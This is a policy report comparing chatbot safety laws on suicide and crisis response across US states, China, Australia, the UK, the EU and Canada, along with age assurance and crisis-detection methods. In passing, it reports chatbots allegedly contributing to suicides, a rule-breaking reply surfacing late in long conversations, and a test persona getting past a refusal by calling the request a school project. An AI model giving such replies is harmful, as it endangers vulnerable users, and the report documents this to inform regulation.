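| Crisis protocol | New York S-3008C (2025) | Since November 2025 |
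| Crisis protocol | California SB 243 (2025) | Since January 2026, with annual reports from July 2027 |
| Prescribed features | Washington HB 2225 (2026) | From January 2027 |
| Prescribed features | Oregon SB 1546 (2026) | From January 2027 |
| Risk assessment and audit | California SB 1119 (2026) | Mostly from July 2027, with first audits due by 2029 |

None of the five bans minors outright or rests on a general duty of care. Ambrose warns that such a patchwork of rules complicates compliance without protecting children much better. But the five overlap considerably. All require some form of crisis protocol, and a large operator can build one product that meets the strictest version of each rule.

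A federal law could replace the patchwork, but Congress had not passed one by the end of November 2026. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for or guard against harms to children. Neither the GUARD Act nor the SAFE KIDS Act had been enacted. Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June as a framework for child safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

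Two larger packages have advanced further in Congress. The House passed its bipartisan set of children's online safety measures on 29 June (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a rival package on 5 August. According to Birnbaum's *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (2026), its chatbot provisions are privacy safeguards and "family accounts" that would let parents manage a child's use.

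Parental control is easier to agree on than a ban, but it also has critics. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) objects in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that one such federal bill would impose a single approach on every household.

The chatbot provisions are tied to a dispute between the two chambers that is mainly about a duty of care for social media. The Senate package includes the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to exercise reasonable care to prevent harm to minors, and the House version omits that requirement. Several senators called the House bills "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. NetChoice, a technology trade group, says the Senate's approach would give federal officials more say over what children read. Birnbaum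 reported that the chambers planned to start negotiating a compromise in the autumn.

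## Comparable rules in other countries

While Congress negotiates, other national governments regulate chatbots. China has the most detailed rule about what a company must do when a user is suicidal. Australia and the United Kingdom rely mainly on laws about harmful material, while the European Union relies mainly on transparency rules and a ban on manipulation. Canada had no law written for chatbots at the time of the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

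| Place | Main rule | Status in December 2026 | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Interim measures on human-like AI services | In force since 15 July 2026 | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other state bodies |
| Australia | Age-Restricted Material Codes | In force since March 2026 | eSafety Commissioner |
| Australia | Digital Duty of Care Act | Passed on 25 November 2026, with some takedown powers already in effect | eSafety Commissioner |
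| United Kingdom | Online Safety Act 2023 | In force; the government promised in February 2026 to extend it to all chatbots | Ofcom |
| European Union | AI Act | Bans in force since February 2025, chatbot disclosure since August 2026 | National authorities and the EU's AI Office |
| European Union | Digital Fairness Act | Not yet law; the European Commission consulted on it in 2025 | Not settled |
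| Canada | Federal privacy law | In force, but not written for chatbots | Privacy Commissioner |

### China

China's measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt unless they involve such interaction. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa has translated the full text as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

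Article 13 sets out two levels of response. If a provider finds that a user is in extreme distress, the chatbot must promptly offer calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. If the user is clearly in a life-threatening situation, such as attempting suicide, the provider must intervene to help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The provider should already have their contact details, because Article 12 requires providers to ask users for them in the service agreement. The crisis duty covers adults as well as children.

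The 2025 draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)*, went further. Article 11 would have required a human to take over the conversation once a user explicitly spoke of carrying out suicide or self-harm. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) called this requirement "striking and logistically complicated". They also relayed the scholar Jeremy Daum's concern that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user believed was private could make the crisis worse.

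The final measures do not require human takeover. The regulators also removed it from what a provider's safety assessment must cover, so the omission looks deliberate.

Another deletion, which has attracted less attention, is the draft's requirement that providers restrict or cut off users who presented a major safety danger and report the matter to the authorities. The corresponding article in the final text covers dangerous services instead of users and contains no duty to report. Of all the foreign texts, the draft clause came closest to covering the Tumbler Ridge case, in which OpenAI banned an account but did not tell the police.

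The regulators also softened the rule on long use. The draft would have required providers to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, while the final measures require a reminder every two hours to pay attention to the time. Neither version requires the chatbot to end the session. The rules for children became stricter in one respect. The draft would have allowed emotional companionship with a guardian's consent, but the final measures ban providers from offering minors virtual partners or relatives.

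Providers must submit a safety assessment to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how the provider identifies and responds to users in extreme situations. App stores must check that a provider has done this before listing its app.

The draft had no fines of its own. The final measures allow fines of up to 100,000 yuan for serious violations, or 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) where a violation harms someone's life or health, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Those sums are trivial for a large technology company. Regulators can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which is a more serious threat.

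Several companies withdrew companion features before they were ordered to. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of China's largest consumer assistants, announced in early July that they would withdraw the features that let users build characters and companions. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reported that Tencent had already removed a similar feature in June, and that users were protesting about losing their chat histories. Doubao attributed its decision to "product function adjustments", but the feature was due to go offline on the day the rules took effect. When a provider shuts down a companion, the measures require only that it announce the shutdown, although users who depend on the companion may find its sudden disappearance distressing.

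The Chinese scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) also criticise the final text in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. They argue that its definitions need work, that it doesn't make clear which companies in the supply chain carry the duties, and that it relies on a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, to which they would add the user's mental condition. Latham & Watkins doubt that the measures reach providers outside China.

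Defenders of China's rules emphasise the social problem. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20 percent said they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people. It also quotes Chen Liang, a law dean in Chongqing, who expects the rules to move companies away from maximising engagement. The survey may justify having rules for children, but it doesn't address the complaint that these rules are imprecise.

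### Australia

Australia's codes regulate chatbots based on the material they produce. Industry bodies drafted the codes, and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registered them, which made them legally enforceable. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* lists generative AI services and companion chatbots among the products the codes cover.

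Under Australia's codes, a companion chatbot must either be unable to generate sexually explicit and similar material or use age assurance (any way of establishing or estimating a user's age) to keep children away from it. eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant said in a statement on companion chatbots that the codes also require "appropriate crisis and mental health information and services". This requirement is similar to the referral duty in California's SB 243.

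When a company breaches a code, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, first directs it to comply. The company risks the largest fine, up to A$49.5 million, only if it disobeys that direction. This warning is fair when a code is new, but it weakens the incentive to comply from the start.

One criticism of the codes is that companies wrote their own rules. eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) describes the codes as drafted "by industry, for industry" and acknowledges that they focus on images and videos. In their defence, it says that the public was consulted, that eSafety registered the codes only because they provided appropriate safeguards, and that eSafety will act against systemic non-compliance. Acting only on systemic failures would offer little to a family whose child received one harmful answer.

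eSafety had begun questioning companion providers before the codes started. In October 2025 it sent legal notices to four of them, demanding an account of how they protected children, and eSafety warned of penalties of up to A$825,000 a day for failing to respond. Character Technologies reported that it had made or planned several changes, including age assurance, limits on open-ended chat and a system for analysing users' sentiment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Character Technologies*. The notices seem to have got results, though the company was also facing the Garcia lawsuit at the time.

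Two months after the codes took effect, eSafety (2026) announced that it had issued a direction under them to a "nudify" service, which makes fake nude images. The case shows that the regulator is willing to act quickly, but it did not test the crisis requirement.

Parliament has since passed a much broader law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The Act covers AI chatbot providers, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. Companies must carry out written risk assessments every year and strengthen protections for under-18s against material about suicide (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*).

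In October the House of Representatives added a provision aimed at companion chatbots. It extends the list of harms to children to include behaviour that "simulates emotional intimacy and encourages or fosters a child's dependence on it", according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny. The behaviour must do both, so a warm tone alone would not be enough. Children may keep using chatbots under the provision, according to Telecompaper, whereas California's vetoed AB 1064 risked shutting them out.

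Australia's online safety law allows fines of up to 5 percent of a company's global revenue and gives users a right to sue, according to Stan (2026), in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*. Australia will thus combine two approaches that Singer and Sheehan had contrasted, China's reliance on regulators and California's reliance on lawsuits.

*Digital duty of care* (2026), a commentary on the September draft by the law firm Mallesons, said the new regime would replace the existing industry codes and might chill free expression. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) also discussed the clarity of the standard, privacy and the burden on companies. According to iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech*, eSafety rejected the free-speech warning,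 arguing that internet companies rely on engagement to make money. This argument supports regulation in general but doesn't answer the objection to a vague duty.

Telecompaper reported that the first powers to take effect, by early December, concerned fake nudes and faster removal of abusive posts. Companion chatbots remain subject to the codes until the new duty replaces them.

### The United Kingdom

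The UK's Online Safety Act regulates services where users share material with one another, as well as search services and pornography sites. The government designed it with social media in mind and introduced the bill before ChatGPT existed. In an open letter of November 2024, the communications regulator Ofcom said the Act covers chatbots that search several websites or databases, chatbots on services where users can share what they make, and tools that generate pornography. A chatbot that talks privately with one person and draws only on its own model can fall outside the Act.

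The UK's Online Safety Act requires the providers it covers to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal material, including encouragement of suicide, and to take proportionate steps to reduce that risk. Providers whose services children are likely to use must also protect them from legal material that promotes suicide or self-harm. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's best-known chatbot case is an investigation of X, begun in January 2026, over sexualised images made with the Grok chatbot.

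Critics focused on the gap for private chatbots. In February 2026 the government accepted the point and promised to amend the Crime and Policing Bill so that the Act's duties on illegal content would cover all chatbots. It also said it would consult on restricting children's use of chatbots. The amendment would close the gap only for illegal content, and a chatbot that carries on chatting after a user mentions suicide, without encouraging it, has probably not produced any.

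### The European Union

The AI Act's main rule for ordinary chatbots is that people must know they are dealing with a machine. The rule applied from 2 August 2026, as Duball noted beforehand in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

A stricter provision bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways that materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of turnover. The ban might cover companion chatbots that exploit teenagers' loneliness, but a regulator would have to prove the distortion and its link to the harm. OpenAI disputes a similar causal link in Raine.

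One criticism of the disclosure duty is that it addresses a mistake few users make. It may also do little for someone with a delusion like the one alleged in the Gavalas case. Supporters of the EU's approach can answer that the AI Act was meant to work alongside other laws. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to fine Luka, which makes the companion app Replika, €5 million, partly because it failed to check users' ages. New EU product liability rules, which cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and allow compensation for medically recognised psychological harm.

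The proposed Digital Fairness Act would update EU consumer law to deal with addictive and manipulative design. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, social media and video platforms, though parents could consent for children from 13.

### Canada

No Canadian statute required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account to the police. Federal privacy law allows, but does not require, a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The Privacy Commissioner can investigate and make recommendations, but cannot impose a fine. The Online Harms Act, an earlier bill that lapsed in January 2025, was aimed at social media, so it might not have covered ChatGPT.

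Canada first responded with political pressure. Federal ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa in February 2026, and the company promised to change how it decides when to alert the police. Ministers also considered including chatbots in new online harms legislation.

A promise obtained this way can take effect within weeks, while a statute may take years. But the promise binds only the company that made it, and no regulator can punish the company for breaking it.

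### One case under four sets of rules

Suppose that a 15-year-old tells a general assistant that she plans to kill herself tonight.

In China, the provider would first have to determine whether the measures apply. If the user has confided in the assistant for weeks, they probably do. If she normally uses it for homework and this is her first personal message, the education exemption may apply, since a single message is hardly "ongoing" emotional interaction.

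Singer and Sheehan describe a test that Hong Yanqing, a member of China's cybersecurity standards committee, proposed while the measures were still a draft. A conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the system actively recognises emotions, the results affect its replies, and it uses a structured empathetic style. An assistant that notices a user's distress and answers gently would meet all three. As a side effect, adding crisis detection to a plain assistant would make the rules more likely to apply to it.

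If the measures apply, the provider must offer help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The text has no exception for a child who is in danger at home. It does not require the provider to call the police or end the conversation.

An Australian provider of a companion chatbot would have to give her crisis and mental health information. It would also have to stop the chatbot from generating age-restricted material about suicide for her, or use age assurance to keep her away from it. The rules for a general assistant are less clear, because eSafety has described the crisis requirement as applying to companion chatbots. Once the new duty of care applies, the provider would have to show that it had taken reasonable steps against a foreseeable harm. If its own systems had flagged the message, a regulator could well expect it to do more than give her a phone number.

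In Britain, the rules for responding to a user who writes "I plan to kill myself tonight" depend on how the assistant works. If it searches the web and counts as a large general search service, Ofcom's code of practice recommends showing crisis information in response to searches about suicide, though it isn't clear that this message is a search. If the assistant only draws on its own model and has no sharing features, the Online Safety Act may not apply without the promised amendment. Even with the amendment, the provider's duty would be to keep the chatbot from encouraging the user to kill herself.

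The EU AI Act requires a chatbot to make clear that it is an AI, unless this is already obvious, and forbids it to manipulate users. Neither rule requires the provider to recognise that a user is in crisis or refer them to anyone, so a chatbot that politely changed the subject could comply.

Only the Chinese measures would require the company to notify someone who might reach a user in crisis quickly. Adam's Law will let an operator in California offer the user a crisis line instead.

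## Which chatbots and which users a rule covers

The Chinese duty to contact a guardian depends on how regulators classify the girl's assistant. American legislators also have to decide what counts as a chatbot, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) found bills in 34 states with widely varying definitions. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) reports that 11 states had passed some kind of chatbot law by June 2026 and describes scope as the most consequential difference between those laws.

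### What counts as a companion

California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities. The system must give "adaptive, human-like responses", be "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and be able to sustain a relationship across several conversations. Adam's Law uses the same definition, which applies whether or not a product was designed or sold as a companion. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a chatbot can qualify if it recalls past conversations and can meet social needs when prompted.

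Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* covers systems "designed to simulate" a sustained, human-like relationship or companionship, but only if they do all three of the following: use what they remember to personalise the conversation, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters.

New York's 2025 law has almost the same test (Emerging Technology Observatory, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*). But on 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed S 9051, which bans a dozen "unsafe" features when a chatbot interacts with a child (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The new law covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" (New York State Senate, 2026, *S. 9051--B*). It leaves the 2025 law in place, so from January 2027 New York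 will use a narrow definition for its crisis protocol, which protects everyone, and a very broad one for its children's rules.

The table applies these definitions to four products.

| Product | California | Oregon, and New York's 2025 law | New York's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic role-play app | Covered | Covered if it does all three things | Covered |
| General assistant with memory | Probably covered | Disputed | Covered |
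| Customer-service bot | Exempt if used only for that | Exempt if used solely for that | Exempt only if it cannot discuss anything else |
| Character in a video game | Exempt if it cannot discuss other subjects | Similar exemption in Oregon; in New York, covered only if it does all three things | Covered if it uses generative AI to converse |

Even the role-play app could fall outside Oregon's definition. Its developer might switch off the unprompted emotional questions and argue that the law no longer applied. The app would become a little less intrusive, but the law would no longer require it to respond to a suicidal user.

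General-purpose assistants are the hardest chatbots to classify. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its April 2026 analysis of AB 1988 that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots, because many such systems recall earlier chats and use emotional language. Lawyers disagree about how New York's 2025 wording applies to the same products. Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reads it as including chatbots that merely act as companions. But a trade association for California's cable and broadband companies recommends the same wording as a way to exclude general-purpose tools.

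Customer-service bots can be difficult to exempt because customers may bring up personal matters, such as a divorce. California and Oregon exempt a bot based on what the business uses it for. New York's 2026 law exempts a bot only if it is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". Training can't guarantee that a language model will always refuse off-topic requests, so a strict reading would deny the exemption to most modern customer-service bots.

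New York's law could also affect games in ways its sponsors may not have intended, because it doesn't exempt them. It bars a chatbot from suggesting to a child that it is a fictional character who is human or alive. If generative AI produced a blacksmith's lines during play in a fantasy game, the character would seem to break that rule whenever he spoke as a blacksmith. Oregon and California avoid this problem by exempting game characters that talk only about the game.

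Legislators must also decide who the operator is. In the laws that Eichen and Leong compared, it is generally whoever offers the chatbot to the public, even if another company built the underlying model. Oregon exempts software that operates solely for customer service, education or patient care in a facility, according to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026). Baker Botts therefore seems to overstate the law's reach when it warns, in *Oregon SB 1546*, that Oregon's definition could cover a hospital with a patient chatbot, a university with an AI tutor, or a retailer whose support portal follows up on purchases. The hospital would be at risk mainly if its chatbot also offered patients companionship.

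SB 243 applies to the operator of a companion chatbot "platform", which the Assembly committee reads as a service offering several chatbots. On that reading, a company with a single chatbot might not need a crisis protocol. Adam's Law closes this gap for children by covering anyone who makes a companion chatbot available, but protection for adults still depends on SB 243's wording.

### The fight over exemptions

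The California Broadband & Video Association objected to AB 1988 because the bill used California's existing definition. The association proposed covering only software "designed, marketed, or optimized" to simulate a social or emotional relationship that also did the three things on New York's list. It argued that this would focus the law on products that raise legitimate concerns.

The committee's own evidence points the other way. Its analysis lists 18 cases in which people allege that a chatbot contributed to self-harm, suicide or violence. Thirteen involve ChatGPT or Gemini, and five involve companion apps such as Character.AI. General assistants have far more users, so the list doesn't show that they are more dangerous per user. But a definition that excluded them would exclude most of the cases that prompted the legislation, including Raine. (The word "optimized" might bring some of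 them back in, if a plaintiff could show that a company had tuned its assistant to encourage attachment.)

Other states have had a similar dispute over narrower clauses. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with the law Oregon had just passed. All the bills except Georgia's added an exemption for chatbots housed within another service. Critics feared this would cover products from companies such as Google and Meta, which can put a chatbot inside a search engine or a social media app. A company could then have a crisis duty for a model in a standalone chatbot app but not for the same model inside another service.

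Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, NPR, 2026) found that the technology industry had contributed heavily to drafting many state bills, and that some of the laws enacted in 2026 exempt most of the most popular chatbots.

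Eichen and Leong, by contrast, list the laws of Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska among the broadest in scope because they cover any publicly available conversational AI service that primarily simulates human conversation. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a law may define chatbots very broadly and then exempt the ones people use most.

Google did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its part in the bills. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* says federal law should require disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, ban gamified rewards and mandate "pause-and-direct" protocols for questions about self-harm. Those are real safeguards, but a company can support them and still lobby for an exemption from a state law that requires something similar. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and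 OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill and that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see".

Supplying a legislator with text is ordinary lobbying, and the companies' opponents do it too. In the *People-First Chatbot Bill*, Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) offer state legislators a complete model text, with their names and email addresses at the front. The bill would treat chatbots as products, set liability standards and let a state attorney general write safety rules. More than 70 consumer, digital rights and sexual violence prevention groups have endorsed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. A stronger objection to Google's role is that legislators and the public may not know which company asked for an exemption, or which of its products would benefit.

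### Children or everyone

State chatbot laws tend to vary their duties by the user's age. All 12 laws that Eichen and Leong compared, including one from Hawaii that was awaiting the governor's signature, have a short set of duties toward all users and a longer set toward minors. The duties toward all users are typically to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to respond to expressions of self-harm.

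But the people in the lawsuits are often adults. Twelve of the committee's 18 cases concern adults, counting the 18-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooter. A rule that protected only children would not have covered Zane Shamblin or Jonathan Gavalas. The committee also cites OpenAI data suggesting that about 560,000 of the company's weekly users, some of whom must be adults, may show signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania.

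Rules can reasonably give children more protection than adults, because children have less experience of manipulation and adults have a stronger claim to decide how they spend their time. The committee quotes research finding that users of companion chatbots value comfort without judgement at any hour, and that many know they are not talking to a person. A legislature would struggle to justify cutting off a lonely 50-year-old after an hour because the same limit suits a 13-year-old.

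This argument is strongest for time limits and bans on simulated romance, and much weaker for crisis response. Adam's Law provides for connecting a child in imminent danger directly to 988, the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, while a 19-year-old is entitled only to the referral in SB 243. But a button that calls 988 doesn't restrict adults who don't want to use it, and a company can display it without knowing anyone's age.

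If a law treats children differently, operators need a way to recognise them. SB 243's rules for minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to ask. Oregon's also apply when the operator has "reason to believe" that a user is a minor, and Gluck thinks this probably obliges companies to act on clues in a user's behaviour. Washington's law covers chatbots "directed to minors" even if the operator doesn't know that a user is a minor, but it doesn't define the phrase.

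Arizona's bill would have protected only "an account holder who is a minor", so it might not have covered a child using a free chatbot without an account. Jai Jaisimha, a co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, called this kind of wording a "technical loophole" in an interview with Transformer.

### How Adam's Law establishes a user's age

Adam's Law removes the reward for not asking. An operator must either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. For a chatbot app, Eichen and Leong describe a process that relies on another California statute, the Digital Age Assurance Act:

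1. The operating system collects the user's age when someone sets up an account on the device.
2. When the user downloads and opens the chatbot app, the app must request an age signal.
3. The signal gives one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
4. The operator attaches the bracket to the user's account, and the law then treats the operator as knowing that age range.

This method reveals little to the chatbot company, which receives an age bracket rather than a passport. But the signal can be no more accurate than the age in the device account. A child will look like an adult if they borrow a parent's tablet, or if they gave a false birth year that nobody checked.

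Someone who opens a chatbot in a web browser may send no age signal. The operator must then have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor", a standard from California's 2024 social media law. The state's Attorney General proposed rules for making that determination in May 2026 and is due to finish them by the end of the year. The draft permits estimating age from a face, checking government identification, and using cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without disclosing anything else, but it does not permit self-declaration. California may therefore accept a birth date typed into a phone but not one typed into a website.

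An operator that wants to avoid all this can apply the child protections to every user. But under the text reproduced by GovBuddy, it can't relax the default settings until it actually knows that a user is an adult, so adults would face the children's time limits and memory restrictions. Few operators could sell subscriptions to a general assistant on those terms, so most large ones will probably check ages.

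The age-determination section also lacks the delayed start date that the law gives its main child protections. Operators may therefore have to begin determining users' ages in January 2027, six months before those protections take effect.

Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, so it doesn't need to define a companion. Colorado's attorney general released draft regulations in August, and Eichen and Leong say these suggest that largely the same techniques will satisfy both states.

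New York's 2026 law prohibits an operator from providing any of the features it restricts until the operator has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. Until state rules on these methods take effect, the operator must offer more than one, including at least one that does not use government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. The operator may accept a user's own claim to be under 18, but not a claim to be an adult. It must delete the information it collected immediately after the check, unless another law requires it to be kept.

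### How often age estimation is wrong

Facial age estimation has a large margin of error compared with the age difference between a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, evaluated six algorithms in 2024. The lowest average error on its visa photographs was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in its 2014 test. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. Newer algorithms may do better, but a selfie taken in poor light is harder to judge than a visa photograph.

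For a rough calculation, suppose the average error is 3.1 years and errors follow a bell curve, equally likely to be too high or too low. If an operator accepts everyone whose estimated age is 18 or over, about 30 percent of 16-year-olds will pass as adults. Raising the threshold to 25 cuts that to about 1 percent, but nearly 80 percent of 22-year-olds will then fail and have to prove their age another way, most likely with identification. Real errors vary with age, lighting and the algorithm, so these percentages illustrate the trade-off and don't predict any product's performance.

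An operator can therefore mistake fewer children for adults only by mistaking more adults for children, and vice versa, unless it buys a better algorithm or asks for documents. A law that requires "reasonable" age assurance without stating an acceptable error rate leaves the company or the regulator to choose the balance between these mistakes. Their consequences are unequal, because an adult mistaken for a child loses features until she proves her age, while a child mistaken for an adult may lose every protection the law gives to minors.

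### How broad coverage should be

The best reason for broad coverage is that people don't keep to a product's intended purpose. Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and nobody defining the product by its marketing would have predicted what he later used it for. Broad wording also makes it harder for companies to escape the law by slightly redesigning a product.

The burden is heaviest for small firms, particularly those that license another company's model. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that these firms may have limited knowledge of the chatbot's capabilities and limited control over its design, yet they face the legal risk. Adam's Law delays audits for operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue, but they must still determine users' ages and, if they admit children, carry out risk assessments and build parental controls.

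Under Adam's Law, an operator can avoid most of that work by excluding minors, in which case it need only check ages and publish a description of its method. For a small firm with few teenage customers, that will often be the cheapest way to comply, so the law gives companies a financial reason to shut minors out, the outcome Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 to avoid. Many teenagers could lose access, since about half report using companion chatbots, according to a Minnesota Attorney General's report that the Assembly committee cites.

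Teenagers who keep their access may find the product less useful and possibly less safe. New York's 2026 law bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's mental health that is more than 12 hours old or comes from an earlier session. Unlike Adam's Law, it makes no exception for the child's safety. A literal reading could stop an assistant from connecting warning signs that a child shows over several weeks, although a separate monitoring system might fall outside the ban.

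Age checks also collect data from adults. An age bracket from a phone reveals much less than a face scan or a driving licence, so Bagchi's claim to Transformer that there is "no way to verify a user is a minor without being privacy invasive" is too strong. The privacy concern is more serious on the web, where a person who wants to talk anonymously about suicide may close the page when it asks for identification. Courts have begun to rule on whether age checks burden adults' speech.

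Legislators can set a different scope for each duty in a law. They could require every conversational chatbot to respond when any user is in crisis, since that duty needs no age check. They could apply time limits, memory restrictions and bans on simulated romance only when minors use products that sustain a relationship. Fewer companies would then have to establish users' ages, but those offering a general assistant with memory usually still would.

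## Requiring a chatbot to detect a crisis

A duty to respond to users in crisis does little if the operator's software fails to recognise them, and sometimes nobody else can. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts the death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. The laws in New York and California require operators to look for such users but leave the method to the operator.

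### How detection works

The simplest method is a keyword list. The software treats any message that contains a listed word or phrase as a warning. This is inexpensive, and a regulator can read the list. But a list that contains "killing me" will flag "this homework is killing me", and it will miss "they'd all be better off without me" unless somebody added that phrase. Misspellings, slang and other languages cause more misses.

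A classifier copes better with new wording because it learns from many examples that people have labelled. Lowering its threshold flags more people in crisis, but also more people who are fine. A score of 50 percent means that half of such messages come from people at risk only if the developer has checked the scores against real cases and adjusted them. The Raines' lawyers' count of messages that scored above 50 percent therefore shows how strongly OpenAI's system reacted, but not how likely each message was to be a true warning.

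OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that some content had got past its blocks, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe it was, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. New thresholds can't help when no single message is alarming. Suppose a man mentions on Monday that he has lost his job, on Wednesday that he has found someone to take his dog, and on Friday that he feels calm at last. A friend might be worried by Friday, but a classifier that scored the three messages separately would probably pass them all.

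A language model can instead read the whole conversation and judge the messages together. The chatbot's own model does something like this whenever it replies, and an operator can also run a second model solely to look for risk. This takes more computation, because the transcript grows with every turn. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that use conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals what the user intends.

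Context also helps with fiction, though not perfectly. A novelist may write lines that would be frightening if they were about the novelist, and a user in danger may present a real question as research. *ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media's report on its tests of that product, includes an invented 13-year-old who asked for help hurting herself. When ChatGPT redirected her, she asked again and said it was for a school project.

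Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, avoids having to decide whether a crisis is real or fictional. Its classifier reacts to both, according to the AI news site Toolnavs, and triggers a banner that lists crisis services, as Learn Anthropic describes. The banner barely inconveniences a novelist, but the same classifier would be a bad choice for locking accounts.

Some patterns emerge only over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual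 accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note can affect how ChatGPT treats someone in a later, unrelated chat.

A user's history doesn't help a chatbot detect a crisis when the user mentions suicide for the first time or opens a new account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. Using that history also requires the company to keep notes about people's worst moments.

Operators can combine these methods, for instance by using an inexpensive classifier to choose which conversations to send to a larger model. The larger model never receives the cases the classifier misses, so if each detects 95 percent of the cases it receives, together they detect about 90 percent.

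### Why long conversations are harder

A chatbot can recognise a crisis early in a conversation and still give a dangerous reply later. OpenAI gave the example of ChatGPT correctly pointing to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, then, many messages later, giving an answer that breaks its own rules.

The company did not explain why this happens. One likely reason is that a language model predicts each reply from everything before it, so a long run of agreeable replies makes another one more likely. OpenAI's hardest tests use a similar effect. The system card for GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, describes these tests as very long conversations whose earlier turns already contain bad replies from older models.

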